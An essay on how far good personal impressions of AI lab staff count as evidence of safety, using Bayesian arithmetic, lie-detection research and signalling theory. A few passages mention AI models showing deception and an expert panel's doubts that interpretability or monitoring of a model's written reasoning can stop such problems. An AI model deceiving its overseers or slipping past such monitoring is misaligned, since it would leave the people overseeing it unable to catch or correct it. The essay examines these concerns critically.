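# How much weight personal impressions of AI lab staff deserve as evidence of safety

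## What people infer when they vouch for an AI company's staff

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Many researchers think such models could do enormous harm. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or something about as bad. So outsiders want to know whether a given company, or "lab", is handling the danger well. People who have met the staff often answer that they are honest, take the risks seriously and would stop if they saw something alarming, and offer this as a reason to think the company is safe.

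How strongly a good impression of an AI company's staff supports the belief that the company is safe depends on what the meeting showed and how much else has to be true. A *personal impression* is a judgement of someone's honesty, care or competence that comes from meeting or knowing them. *Structural evidence* is facts about an organisation that are true whether or not one likes its members, such as who can overrule whom, who earns money from what, and what outsiders may inspect. *Sincerity* is meaning what one says. A sincere person can still be wrong or lack the power to act on their beliefs.

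### Why outsiders lean on impressions

AI companies keep much of the information that bears on safety secret. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey completed by the companies. It cannot independently verify the companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. The Index warns that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to measure from outside but which visitors feel able to judge.

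Disclosure seems to be getting worse. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on how much they reveal about their models and found an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of that drop may reflect new indicators and newly added companies, but some firms had also stopped publishing information they used to share. Staff also work with unreleased models weeks before the public does, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out, so someone who talks to a researcher over dinner may learn something that isn't public yet.

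The other reason is that few people make the decisions. Jasmine Sun, a writer who interviews AI researchers in San Francisco, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that because so few people shape frontier AI, their personal beliefs can be "quite load bearing" for what gets built and who can buy it. If she is right, knowing those people is one way to predict what their company will do.

### Three cases of vouching

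On an AI risk forum, someone suggested that Anthropic's engineering leaders would not worry much if their systems showed signs of deception. A commenter who had discussed the subject with the leadership in person replied that this was definitely false, and thought that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and a senior colleague would be quite concerned. The commenter guessed that most of the engineers would be happy to stop work if the leadership told them to. Another participant welcomed this but wanted evidence that did not rest on one person's conversations, and asked for an anonymous survey of how likely employees would be, on a scale of one to ten, to stop work for two years on full salary if Amodei asked them to.

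Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, spent several weeks at Anthropic for *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* (2023), which gave him far more exposure than most visitors get. He came to find the staff's anxiety about AI reassuring. He was less sure about one of Amodei's arguments for building powerful models, that if everyone with a conscience abstained, only people without one would build them. Roose noted that this assumes Anthropic's motives will stay pure as competition intensifies, even if its safety work starts to hurt it competitively.

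The hedge fund manager Gavin Baker is a more surprising source of praise, since he was an early backer of SpaceX, which now competes with Anthropic in AI. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay proposing that AI companies slow down together under outside monitoring. Baker objected to leaving a few humans in control of intelligence, but *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that he also said Amodei was surely sincere and that the proposals would be good for Amodei's business in the long run. Praise from a critic deserves more weight than praise from a friend, since the critic gains nothing by it. But Baker vouched only for Amodei's sincerity, and the business benefit he mentioned is a reason why sincerity might not be enough.

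### From "seems sincere" to "safe"

To get from a good impression to a safe company, five things have to hold:

1. The person seems sincere.
2. The person is sincere.
3. The person has sound judgement.
4. The person has power over the decisions that matter.
5. The company's safety methods work.

Any of them can fail while everything above it on the list holds.

Most people who rely on an impression of AI lab staff get it second-hand, and it can be distorted before it reaches them. Suppose a safety researcher finds an executive evasive in private but mentions only the executive's good points in public. Readers would then credit the executive with a sincerity the researcher never saw. ratorthodox, in *Anthropic Is Not Your Friend*, reports that many people in AI safety deliberately criticise the leading labs less in public to stay on good terms with them. Unfavourable reports are no more reliable.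 In August 2026, according to *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应* (瓦砾村夫, 2026), Baker relayed a story from several people he trusted that Amodei had supposedly said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, called this completely false. Listeners had no way of checking either account.

People can also seem sincere without being so. VandeHei (2026), in *How to think about the AI gods*, summarises a later book by Roose, which describes OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, as having a gift for working out what someone wants and giving it to them, "or appear[ing] to". On this account, countless former colleagues complain that Altman tells different people different things. If they are right, each listener could leave a meeting satisfied and discover the inconsistency only by comparing notes with the others. Listeners can't count on noticing the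 problem during the meeting, because people in experiments tell lies from truth only slightly better than chance.

Sound judgement is separate from honesty. According to VandeHei, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected modern AI to come out of a lab governed by scientists and global leaders, and to reach the public only after the big problems were solved. VandeHei treats Hassabis as a purist and gives no hint that he did not mean it. The forecast was wrong, and Hassabis is now racing to catch up with rivals. A safety plan that relied on it would have failed however honest he was.

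Amodei's time at OpenAI is the clearest example of someone with good intentions and too little power. He led a faction that put safety first, against a business-minded faction under Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Alexander writes that Brockman usually won. A visitor in those years could have judged Amodei accurately and still learned very little about what OpenAI was going to do. Running a company gives a person more power, but only up to a point. The Future of Life Institute recounts that when questions arose about Anthropic's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei conceded that he did not know how the system had been used.

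Finally, honest and capable people in full control may be using methods that do not work. The Future of Life Institute's expert panel gave no company better than a D+ for its preparations against extreme risks, and judged even the constructive attempts "entirely inadequate". Panelists doubted two of the field's main hopes, reading a model's internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning, because detecting a problem does not prevent it. The forum commenter's assurance was that Anthropic's leaders would be concerned *if they saw* deception in their models. Whether they would see it depends on the quality of their tests, which nobody can judge from a conversation about the leaders' attitudes.

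Everything on the list has to hold at once, so the doubts compound. Suppose an outsider with a good impression gives each of the four remaining steps an 80% chance, assuming the steps before it hold. The chance that the whole chain holds is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If the outsider became certain that the person was sincere, and learned nothing else, it would rise to about 51%. These numbers are made up, but certainty about sincerity leaves little doubt about the company only if the chances for the other steps are quite high. A company could still be safe if the chain breaks, because strict laws or careful engineers might keep it safe under a dishonest boss.

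### What a meeting can reveal

Calling staff "good people" conflates honesty, competence and concern about risk, though a person can easily have one of these qualities without the others. Baker's comments were about Amodei's honesty. Roose's weeks at Anthropic mostly gave him evidence that staff were concerned about risk. Neither is much evidence of whether the staff are competent at making AI safe, which is harder for a visitor to judge and arguably matters more.

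Honesty and concern do not guarantee restraint. Sun had long off-the-record conversations with researchers at the leading labs and heard plenty of both. Almost everyone admitted they had no idea what to tell an ordinary 17-year-old about preparing for the future. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sun said it is not uncommon for researchers at the labs to put the chance of AI killing everybody at around 10%. They keep building it anyway, many because they believe the benefits will be worth the risk or that somebody else will build it if they don't. Some also want a financial stake in whatever comes next. A visitor could correctly judge such a person to be frank and worried, but would be wrong to conclude that the person was about to slow down.

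Concern is also the trait outsiders can most easily establish without a meeting. Alexander uses documents to argue that AI leaders are sincere. Amodei took part in a long written-up debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in tech and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he spoke publicly about his fear of a race in which companies neglect safety. It is hard to see how anyone could have staged that record to sell a product that did not exist yet, so it seems better evidence than a good conversation in 2026. Even hostile readers tend to accept that the concern is sincere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but still concludes that he puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his worry, since he is not worried enough to delay taking the company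 public.

### What structural evidence looks like

Karpf turns from the man to his company's stock market listing, which bears on incentives. Olson reported in September 2026 that many expected Anthropic to seek $100 billion from investors at a valuation of $2 trillion. That much money gives founders and staff a reason to keep going, whatever their character. In *Anthropic*, a note on the company's published views on safety, Matuschak complained that the company had not discussed anyone's incentives at all. Matuschak argued that if its people claim they will resist the pressure to speed up, they owe readers a long justification.

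One example of a fact about governance is that OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, a power the Future of Life Institute wants removed. Facts about audit include what outside assessors can see and who pays them. Amodei has offered to let evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Karpf immediately asked who would pay their salaries.

People can establish facts of this kind without liking or disliking anyone, but the facts can still mislead. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all pledged to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger thresholds, and according to the Future of Life Institute, all four have since weakened or dropped those pledges. Anyone who treated the pledges as hard facts about the companies made much the same mistake as someone who relies on a personal assurance.

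### The argument from discretion

The best case for impressions starts from the fact that no one can write a rule for every situation a new technology will create. Somebody has to use judgement, and it matters a good deal who does. The companies' published safety frameworks leave plenty of room for judgement, since they sometimes lack numerical thresholds or a clear statement of who decides. If a policy forbids the release of a model with "unacceptable" risk, its effect depends largely on whoever decides what is unacceptable, and that person can often rewrite the policy too.

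Character seems to have influenced at least some decisions. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because it was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. Sun told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic also declines to sell to Chinese companies, although the market would reward it for doing so, and attributed such choices to Amodei's personal beliefs. An analyst with only an organisation chart and the revenue figures would probably have predicted the opposite. Someone who knew Amodei well might have predicted these decisions, but so might a careful reader of his essays.

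I would not want to wave this argument away, but it covers fewer people than the vouching usually does.

This inference applies to the people with discretion over the company's decisions, who are the chief executive, the board and perhaps a few others. The person a visitor gets to know is often an engineer or researcher with no say in whether a model ships. The inference also assumes that getting to know someone can reveal their character, and that their character will hold under pressures the visitor has never seen them face. Karpf thinks that good intentions warp in quite predictable ways once a company stands to gain this much. Anyone who got to know an AI founder ten years ago did so before the founder had a fortune of this size to turn down.

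## How far a good impression should move a belief

An outsider who has dinner with an AI researcher and comes away thinking better of the company has changed a belief because of evidence. Probability theory gives a rule for how large that change should be. Nobody has measured most of the numbers needed to apply this rule to AI companies, so several of the numbers below are guesses, but working through them shows which assumptions matter most.

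### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, and a 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1. The University of Dundee's *Updating odds* gives Bayes' rule in this form:

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times as probable an observation is if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false. In a trial, it is the probability of a piece of evidence if the defendant is guilty, divided by its probability if the defendant is innocent. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The probability is the first number in the odds divided by the sum of the two numbers. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* has an example with odds of 3 to 4, which give a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

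Suppose an outsider thinks a company has a 50% chance of being safe, then meets an employee who seems honest. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), which pools lie-detection experiments, found that people judged 61% of true statements and 53% of lies to be honest. If staff at safe companies always told the truth and staff at unsafe ones always lied, the likelihood ratio would be 0.61/0.53, or about 1.15. The outsider's confidence that the company is safe would rise from 50% to about 53.5%.

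Those figures concern single statements by strangers, so they only illustrate the arithmetic here. Someone who has known a staff member for ten years may well judge their honesty more accurately. But their good impression, too, is evidence of safety only to the extent that it would have been less likely at an unsafe company. Someone who reports that everybody at a lab seemed honest has not said how likely they would have been to get the same impression at an unsafe one.

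### From sincere staff to a safe company

Unsafe companies can also have honest staff, which the calculation so far ignores. Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (1982), treat problems like this as chains of inference. Suppose a witness says that the defendant's car was at the scene of a crime. The jury has to decide whether to believe the witness, then whether the defendant was there with the car, and then how strongly being there suggests guilt. With an AI company, the chain runs from the staff seeming honest, to their being honest, to the company being safe.

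Suppose that staff are sincere at 90% of safe companies and 70% of unsafe ones. An employee can seem honest either by being sincere and winning the visitor's trust, or by being insincere and getting away with it. The chance of seeming honest is therefore:

- at a safe company, 0.9 × 0.61 + 0.1 × 0.53 = 0.602
- at an unsafe company, 0.7 × 0.61 + 0.3 × 0.53 = 0.586

The ratio is now 0.602/0.586, or about 1.03, and the outsider's confidence goes from 50% to 50.7%.

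A better judge of character would learn more from the meeting, but only up to a point. Knowing for certain that the employee was sincere would give a ratio of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, which is the highest that evidence of this employee's sincerity can provide. That ratio would raise a belief from 50% to 56%, from 10% to 12.5%, or from 90% to 92%.

The 70% is a guess, and the true figure may be higher. Many people who defend lab staff, and some who criticise them, think that sincere concern about AI is common across the industry. If they are right, sincerity is a poor way to tell a safe lab from an unsafe one. If 90% of safe labs and 90% of unsafe labs had sincere staff, the ratio would be 1, and even the mind-reader would learn nothing about safety.

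The same test applies to structural evidence. If 90% of safe companies and 70% of unsafe ones have a safety committee, learning that a company has one also raises the probability that it is safe from 50% to only 56%.

This ceiling applies only to what a meeting reveals about sincerity. A visitor with technical knowledge who spent the evening asking how the company tests its models might also learn something about its methods, which would be separate evidence.

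### More judges of the same person

Adding more judges of the same employee can't raise the chance that the company is safe above 56%, the figure a mind-reader would reach. Suppose ten people judge the employee with the ordinary accuracy above, make their mistakes independently, and all find the employee honest. An outsider can then be about 94% sure that the employee is sincere, but the chance that the company is safe rises only to 54.4%. With twenty judges, it rises to 55.8%.

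Condorcet's jury theorem holds that a majority vote approaches certainty as the jury grows, provided that each juror is right more often than not and that jurors err independently. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) objected that jurors usually see the same evidence. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, for example, that hair can mislead every juror. They showed that, as the jury grows, the majority's chance of being right then approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 100%. Sincere staff at an unsafe company are misleading evidence of this sort, so sending more visitors to meet them will not correct the error.

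A majority vote has another weakness here. Dietrich and List assume that each juror reads the evidence correctly more than half the time, but people in the lie-detection experiments believed 53% of lies. At that rate, most of a large crowd would judge a liar honest, just as they would an honest person. The two cases would differ only in the size of the majority, about 53% for the liar and 61% for the honest person.

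### When an impression would matter a great deal

A good impression is strong evidence only if the judge is good at telling sincere people from insincere ones and sincere staff are much rarer at unsafe companies than at safe ones. The table shows how confident an outsider should be that a company is safe after starting at 50% and forming a good impression of its staff. It assumes throughout that 90% of safe companies have sincere staff. The very good judge believes 90% of sincere people and 10% of insincere ones.

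| Unsafe companies with sincere staff | Ordinary judge | Very good judge | Mind-reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50.7% | 55.4% | 56.3% |
| 40% | 51.7% | 66.1% | 69.2% |
| 10% | 52.8% | 82.0% | 90.0% |

An ordinary judge learns little in any row, but a very good judge learns a lot if sincere staff are rare at unsafe companies. So how much weight an impression deserves depends partly on why an AI company would be unsafe. If the main danger is a company that knows its models are dangerous and hides it, something like the bottom row applies, and someone who knows the chief executive well is worth listening to. If the main danger is that well-meaning people misjudge the problem, lack power or rely on methods that fail, the top row is closer. Hassabis's failed forecast and the arguments Amodei lost at OpenAI both fit the top row.

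Impressions are better evidence on narrower questions. An employee may know whether the company ran a particular test before releasing a model, but nobody there knows in the same way whether the company is safe. If the employee says the company ran the test, most of the remaining doubt is about the employee's honesty, and a friend who can vouch for that has nearly settled the matter.

### Whom the visitor meets

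Companies can influence which employees talk to visitors, and this can remove most of the evidence a meeting would otherwise provide. Suppose now that 90% of a safe company's staff are sincere, compared with 70% of an unsafe company's, and that each company considers three employees and sends a sincere one if it can. An unsafe company will have a sincere employee to send 97.3% of the time, since the chance that all three are insincere is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3. A safe company will have one 99.9% of the time. Even if nobody lied and the visitor could tell for certain that the chosen employee was sincere, the visitor's belief that the company is safe should only rise from 50% to 50.7%.

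A company with no intent to mislead will still send people who are articulate and enjoy explaining their work. People who already like the staff are also more likely to seek them out, and those who come away unimpressed may keep quiet.

Random selection would make impressions much more useful. If a mind-reader met ten employees picked at random and found all ten sincere, their confidence should rise from 50% to about 92%, because each employee would be new evidence about the company. This is a good argument for the anonymous staff survey that someone on the AI risk forum asked for. An ordinary judge who met ten random employees and thought all ten were honest should still only go from 50% to about 57%.

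### Vouchers who share friends and sources

When ten people vouch for a company, their impressions may not be ten separate observations, because people who know lab staff often know one another. If nine of the ten are repeating what the tenth told them, the listener has one observation and should put the chance that the company is safe at 50.7%. A listener who instead multiplied ten ratios of 1.15 together would get about 4 and conclude that the company is 80% likely to be safe. That calculation treats the ten impressions as separate and also ignores the weak link between sincerity and safety.

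Schum and Martin distinguish two ways in which testimony can overlap. When two witnesses report the same event, the second usually helps only to the extent that the first might be wrong. Witnesses may also report different events that tend to occur together. If one witness saw the defendant at the scene and another found the defendant's coat there, a jury that believes the first learns little from the second. Stories about an executive can overlap in this way too. Once a listener accepts that an executive is truly worried about AI, hearing that the executive loses sleep over it adds little.

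People are bad at allowing for overlap between testimonies without help. In Schum and Martin's study, people who combined a large amount of evidence in their heads counted redundant testimony twice and even treated contradictory testimony as corroboration. These errors disappeared when the same people judged the logical details of the evidence one at a time. A listener can do something similar by asking each person who vouches for a lab's staff whom they met, how often, and how much of their opinion came from somebody else.

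### Vouchers with something at stake

Someone who vouches for a lab's staff may own shares in the company, hope to work there, or have a close friend on the staff. They aren't necessarily lying, but their praise is weaker evidence because they might have offered it anyway. Suppose employees are sincere at 90% of safe companies and 70% of unsafe ones, and an employee's friend knows whether that employee is sincere. The friend always vouches for a sincere employee and, out of loyalty, vouches for an insincere one half the time. Listeners would then hear praise at 95% of safe companies and 85% of unsafe ones. Hearing it should raise their confidence that a company is safe from 50% to 52.8%, instead of the 56% that would be justified if the friend vouched only for sincere employees.

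If this friend refuses to vouch, loyalty can't explain the refusal, and confidence should fall to 25%, the same level as if the listeners knew of the insincerity themselves. For rivals and critics, the discount applies to their complaints instead of their praise.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if making it has no direct effect on what the speaker gains or loses. Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a company that wants to give a worker either a demanding job or an undemanding one, depending on her ability. If she would also be happiest in the job that suits her, the company can ask about her ability, because she has no reason to lie. If she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability because it pays better, she will claim high ability, and the company will learn nothing from her answer.

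When a lab employee tells an outsider that the company takes safety seriously, the statement is usually weak evidence, since careful and careless companies both want outsiders to believe it. An employee who advises a close friend on whether to join a particular team has more reason to be accurate, because bad advice would hurt the friend and probably the friendship. What lab staff tell friends who are thinking of joining may therefore be better evidence than what they tell visitors.

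Farrell and Rabin concede that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. But reluctance to lie does not make claims accurate. Kartik modelled speakers who face a penalty for lying and found that they almost always exaggerate, and that some speakers of different quality make the same top claims. "We take safety extremely seriously" may be one of these claims. How much the listener learns depends on how large the penalty is.

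A *costly signal* is an act that an insincere party would find too costly to imitate. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows how one can work, using an example in which some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. The employer cannot tell them apart but can see how much education they have. Education does not make anyone more productive, but *y* units of it cost the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones only *y*/2, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a required amount, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else.

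The less productive workers will skip education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, or when *y\** is above 1. The more productive workers will get it if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, or when *y\** is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. If the requirement is below 1, everyone meets it, and if it is above 2, nobody does. Either way, the employer learns nothing.

So an expensive signal is good evidence only if sending it would hurt an untrustworthy person more than a trustworthy one. A large safety research budget is expensive, but a careless company might pay for one too, because it attracts recruits and pleases regulators. Letting an outside inspector read internal messages is a better signal, since a company with something to hide has far more to lose from it. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, which lost it a contract, is somewhere in between. A company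 that cared only about revenue would have been less willing to refuse, though it might have wanted the good publicity. The refusal is also better evidence of Anthropic's views on weapons and surveillance than of its ability to control its models.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies this idea to AI and sorts costly signals by how the sender pays for them:

- *Tying hands* means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing or expensive to break.
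- *Sunk costs* are paid from the start, as with investment in testing facilities.
- *Instalment costs* fall due later, as with continuing outside verification of AI systems.
- *Reducible costs* are paid up front, but the sender can recover them over time, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret.

A commitment binds a company only if breaking it would hurt the company. The four companies that weakened or dropped their pledges to pause evidently found the consequences bearable.

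Even a costly signal that proved sincerity beyond doubt would leave an outsider no more confident than the mind-reader in the earlier example, who reached only 56%. The signal does more if the act itself makes the company safer, as an inspection might by finding a problem in time.

### Signals and indices

Robert Jervis, a scholar of international politics, drew a related distinction in 1970 between *signals* and *indices*. According to Snyder's *Robert Jervis* (2000), signals are indications of intent that an actor can give "on the cheap", while indices are evidence of likely behaviour that is too costly to fake, or too much a part of what the actor is. Snyder equates the two with cheap talk and costly signals. Spence borrowed Jervis's terms but defined them differently. For Spence, a signal is any observable characteristic that a person can change, including an expensive education, and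 an index is one they cannot, such as age.

An assurance over dinner is a signal in Jervis's sense. But visitors usually also notice things like a pause before a hard question or unease about the next model, and treat these as indices because they look involuntary, as some of them probably are. Diplomats who favour meeting in person make a similar case, and *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (Holmes 2013) defends them against the charge that such meetings are only cheap talk.

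But Jervis also studied how actors manipulate indices, and an AI company could do this without anyone pretending. A company that knows visitors find anxious staff reassuring, as Roose did, has a reason to introduce them to its most anxious employees, whose anxiety may be real. Amodei's remarks from 2013 are a better index because nobody can change them now.

### When a bad impression weighs more

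In the original example, learning for certain that an employee is sincere raises an outsider's belief that the company is safe from 50% to 56%, while learning that the employee is insincere lowers it to 25%. Sincere staff are common at both safe and unsafe companies, so finding one is only weak evidence of safety, but insincere staff are three times as common at unsafe companies. The small rises and large falls average out to no change because the outsider would find a sincere employee four times out of five.

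If the company chose whom the visitor met, the difference is larger still. Suppose again that it picks from three employees and sends a sincere one if it can, but the visitor finds out that this employee is insincere. Then all three must be insincere, which would happen 2.7% of the time at an unsafe company and 0.1% at a safe one. The visitor's confidence that the company is safe should fall from 50% to about 4%.

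These large falls require that somebody has established insincerity, for instance by catching an executive in a claim that the company's own documents contradict. A feeling that someone is shifty is much weaker evidence. On the lie-detection figures, an employee would seem dishonest 39.8% of the time at a safe company and 41.4% of the time at an unsafe one, so a bad feeling should lower the outsider's belief that the company is safe only from 50% to 49%. *Accuracy of deception judgments* also reports that people look deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, so an honest researcher who badly wants to convince a visitor could come across worse than a relaxed liar.

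Some bad impressions have little to do with safety. Arrogance and awkwardness may be as common at careful companies as at careless ones. Any company with thousands of employees will have some dishonest ones, so a story about one of them is weak evidence if people have searched the whole staff for such stories. Dishonesty is much more serious in the person who decides whether a model is safe to release.

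## Experiments on telling lies from truth

The lie-detection figures in the calculations above come from decades of experiments in which psychologists ask some people to lie and others to detect the lies. Judging a stranger on video is different from having dinner with an AI researcher, but psychologists have tested several of the differences, and most affect accuracy less than one might expect.

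### The standard experiment

A researcher films volunteers, usually students, as they describe something they have seen or give an opinion. They lie half the time, on the researcher's instructions, and otherwise tell the truth. Other people then watch the recordings and decide which statements are lies. Someone who guessed would be right 50% of the time.

*Accuracy of deception judgments*, by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, covers 206 documents with results from 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, about 41 people judged 16 strangers, each of whom spoke for just under a minute. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, recognising 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

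Hardly any experiment did much better than 54%. Fewer than one in seven groups of judges averaged above 60%, and the best averaged 73%. The extreme scores, high and low, came from experiments with few judgements, where luck matters most. An accuracy of 54% is still better than guessing, and Bond and DePaulo point out that the effect is larger than most that social psychologists study, but it isn't much use to someone with only one meeting to go on.

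Seeing the speaker hardly helped. Judges who watched video without sound were right 50.5% of the time. Those who only heard the speaker or only read a transcript did about as well as those who could both see and hear the speaker. These experiments give no reason to think that a sceptic who meets a lab's staff can judge their honesty better than one who reads a written interview with them, though meeting them may reveal some other qualities.

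### Whether some people are better judges

Individuals barely differ in their ability to detect lies, according to Hartwig and Bond's summary, in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (2011), of a 2008 study by Bond and DePaulo that used 247 samples of judges. A few judges in any experiment will score very well, but this can happen by chance, just as a few people will call most of a series of coin tosses correctly. There is therefore little reason to think that the people who vouch for lab staff are much better than average at detecting lies.

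Professional experience doesn't seem to help either. In 19 studies, researchers showed the same statements to lay people and to people whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. The professionals were no more accurate. Across all the experiments that Bond and DePaulo collected, professionals averaged less than 55% accuracy and were a little more suspicious than everyone else.

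Confidence is also a poor guide to who can detect lies. DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997) pooled 18 samples in *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* and found almost no correlation between judges' confidence and their accuracy (.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one). More confident judges were more inclined to believe speakers, truthful or not. Judges who were closer to the speaker also felt more confident, about lies as well as truths. So a friend's certainty that an AI executive is honest may come mostly from the friendship.

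*Confidence Can Be Used to Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions* objects that this research tested whether confident people are more accurate, when it is arguably more important whether people are more accurate in the decisions they feel confident about. If people can tell lies from truth at all, some cases should be clearer than others and should feel clearer too. The paper finds that high-confidence decisions are indeed more accurate than low-confidence ones. This is compatible with the earlier finding. A listener learns little from someone's general confidence in their judgement, but it may be worth asking whether that person is surer about this executive than about the others they have met.

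### Why lies are hard to see

People might do badly because they look for the wrong signs, or because the signs are too faint for anyone to use. Popular beliefs about lying suggest the first explanation. When researchers surveyed people in 58 countries, avoiding eye contact was the most common sign of lying that people named in 51 of them. But BBC Science Focus' *How to actually catch a liar* describes a survey in which 82% of deception researchers agreed that liars are no more likely than honest people to look away.

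But people don't judge by the signs they name. Hartwig and Bond pooled studies of 153 groups of speakers and calculated how strongly each of 66 features correlated with seeming deceptive. Eye contact correlated only weakly (−.15). Competence had the strongest correlation (−.59), meaning that people tend to believe speakers who seem competent and to take those who seem incompetent for liars. Competence had almost no correlation with actual lying (−.02), although that figure rests on only three small studies. AI researchers are often very capable, so a visitor impressed by how well they understand their subject may come away thinking they are honest as well.

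Apart from exceptions like competence, people mostly look for the right signs of lying. Hartwig and Bond compared how strongly 57 signs were related to seeming deceptive and to actually being deceptive, and found a correlation of .59 between the two. In studies that measured both on the same speakers, it was .72. But the real signs are weak, with an average correlation of only about .09 with lying, compared with .25 with seeming to lie.

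They then split judges' accuracy, which is .21 when expressed as a correlation, into three parts:

.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

The .36 measures how well a statistical formula can predict lying from the speaker's behaviour. The .63 measures how well a similar formula can predict the judges' verdicts, and it is lower if judges are inconsistent. The .93 measures how closely the two formulas agree. If judges became perfectly consistent and weighted every sign correctly, the last two numbers would both be 1, but accuracy would still be only .36. In studies of other kinds of judgement, the number corresponding to .36 averages .80.

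The .93 may be too high, because the calculation assumes that the errors of the two formulas are unrelated. Hartwig and Bond put the figure between .73 and .86 if the errors are slightly related, as they are in other fields. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, also objects to treating signs as independent when they tend to occur together. But even with the lower estimate, .36 is still the smallest of the three numbers, so better training in reading people's behaviour could improve lie detection only to a limited extent.

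Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, thinks that people respond to an overall demeanour, such as seeming confident, friendly or authentic. Many people's demeanour doesn't match what is going on inside them. An honest autistic person, for example, may come across as deceptive. Conversely, *In their own words*, a study of fraud victims and people who narrowly escaped fraud, notes that a few deceivers are convincing liars. I suspect that founders of large companies are more likely to be convincing than students are, since founders have spent years persuading investors and recruits.

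### Truth-default theory

The judges in these experiments called about 56% of statements true, although only half of them were. Psychologists call this *truth bias*, the tendency to judge statements honest whether or not they are. Levine explains it in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* by arguing that people normally presume others are honest, and don't consider that someone might be lying unless something triggers suspicion.

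Levine began to think this way as a graduate student, when he ran an experiment that made some judges suspicious and found that even they tended to believe. At first he took this for lazy thinking, but he later decided that the habit is useful because communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time.

If he is right, the experiments overstate how alert people are to lies. Judges in a laboratory know that some of the speakers are lying, but a dinner guest usually has no such warning. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* reports that, according to the theory, people who have not been prompted to think about deception detect almost no lies at the time they hear them.

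The experiments also contain an unrealistic proportion of lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data from the standpoint of Levine's theory and discusses, among other subjects, the even split between lies and truths in nearly all the experiments. Lies are much rarer in ordinary life. Bond and DePaulo estimated that judges would be right about 60% of the time in a place where almost nobody lied, and about 48% of the time where almost everybody did. The judges' ability would be the same in both places, but their accuracy would differ because people are better at recognising truths than lies.

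The table applies the 61% and 47% rates to different shares of lies, assuming that judges don't become more trusting when lies are rare.

| Share of statements that are lies | Judgements that are right | Believed statements that are true | Doubted statements that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 54% | 55% |
| 10% | 60% | 91% | 12% |
| 1% | 61% | 99% | 1% |

When one statement in ten is a lie, 91% of the statements that judges believe are true, but someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time. A person who has trusted hundreds of colleagues and rarely regretted it may therefore think they are a good judge of character, when they have mostly just met honest people. The last column shows that when lies are rare, most of the statements that people doubt are also true.

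So it is usually sensible to believe people. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* adds that trust is worthwhile where honesty is common *and* being fooled does little harm. Most of what AI researchers tell visitors is probably true, so the first condition may well hold, but the second does not when the claim is that a very dangerous technology is under control. Bond and DePaulo warn that liars who can choose where to lie should pick the places where people are most trusting.

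### Objections to the experiments

An executive who lies about safety could lose a company, far more than a student risks by lying in an experiment, and fear of being caught might make the executive's lies easier to spot. In experiments that varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, lies were slightly easier to spot when the speakers cared more, but Bond and DePaulo found no such difference when they compared results across the whole literature. *Why Don't People Lie More?* describes an experiment that used 200 videos about news events and paid speakers to be convincing and judges to be right. The judges were still not much better than chance. Other researchers have studied the lies of murderers, and Bond and DePaulo report that accuracy stays within a few points of 50% for high-stakes lies too. No experiment has tested lies told with a fortune the size of an AI founder's at stake.

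Another objection is that the judges don't know the speakers. Some familiarity helps. Judges who had already seen a speaker were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those who had not. But they were also more inclined to believe the speaker, and Bond and DePaulo say that even long-term acquaintances do little better than chance.

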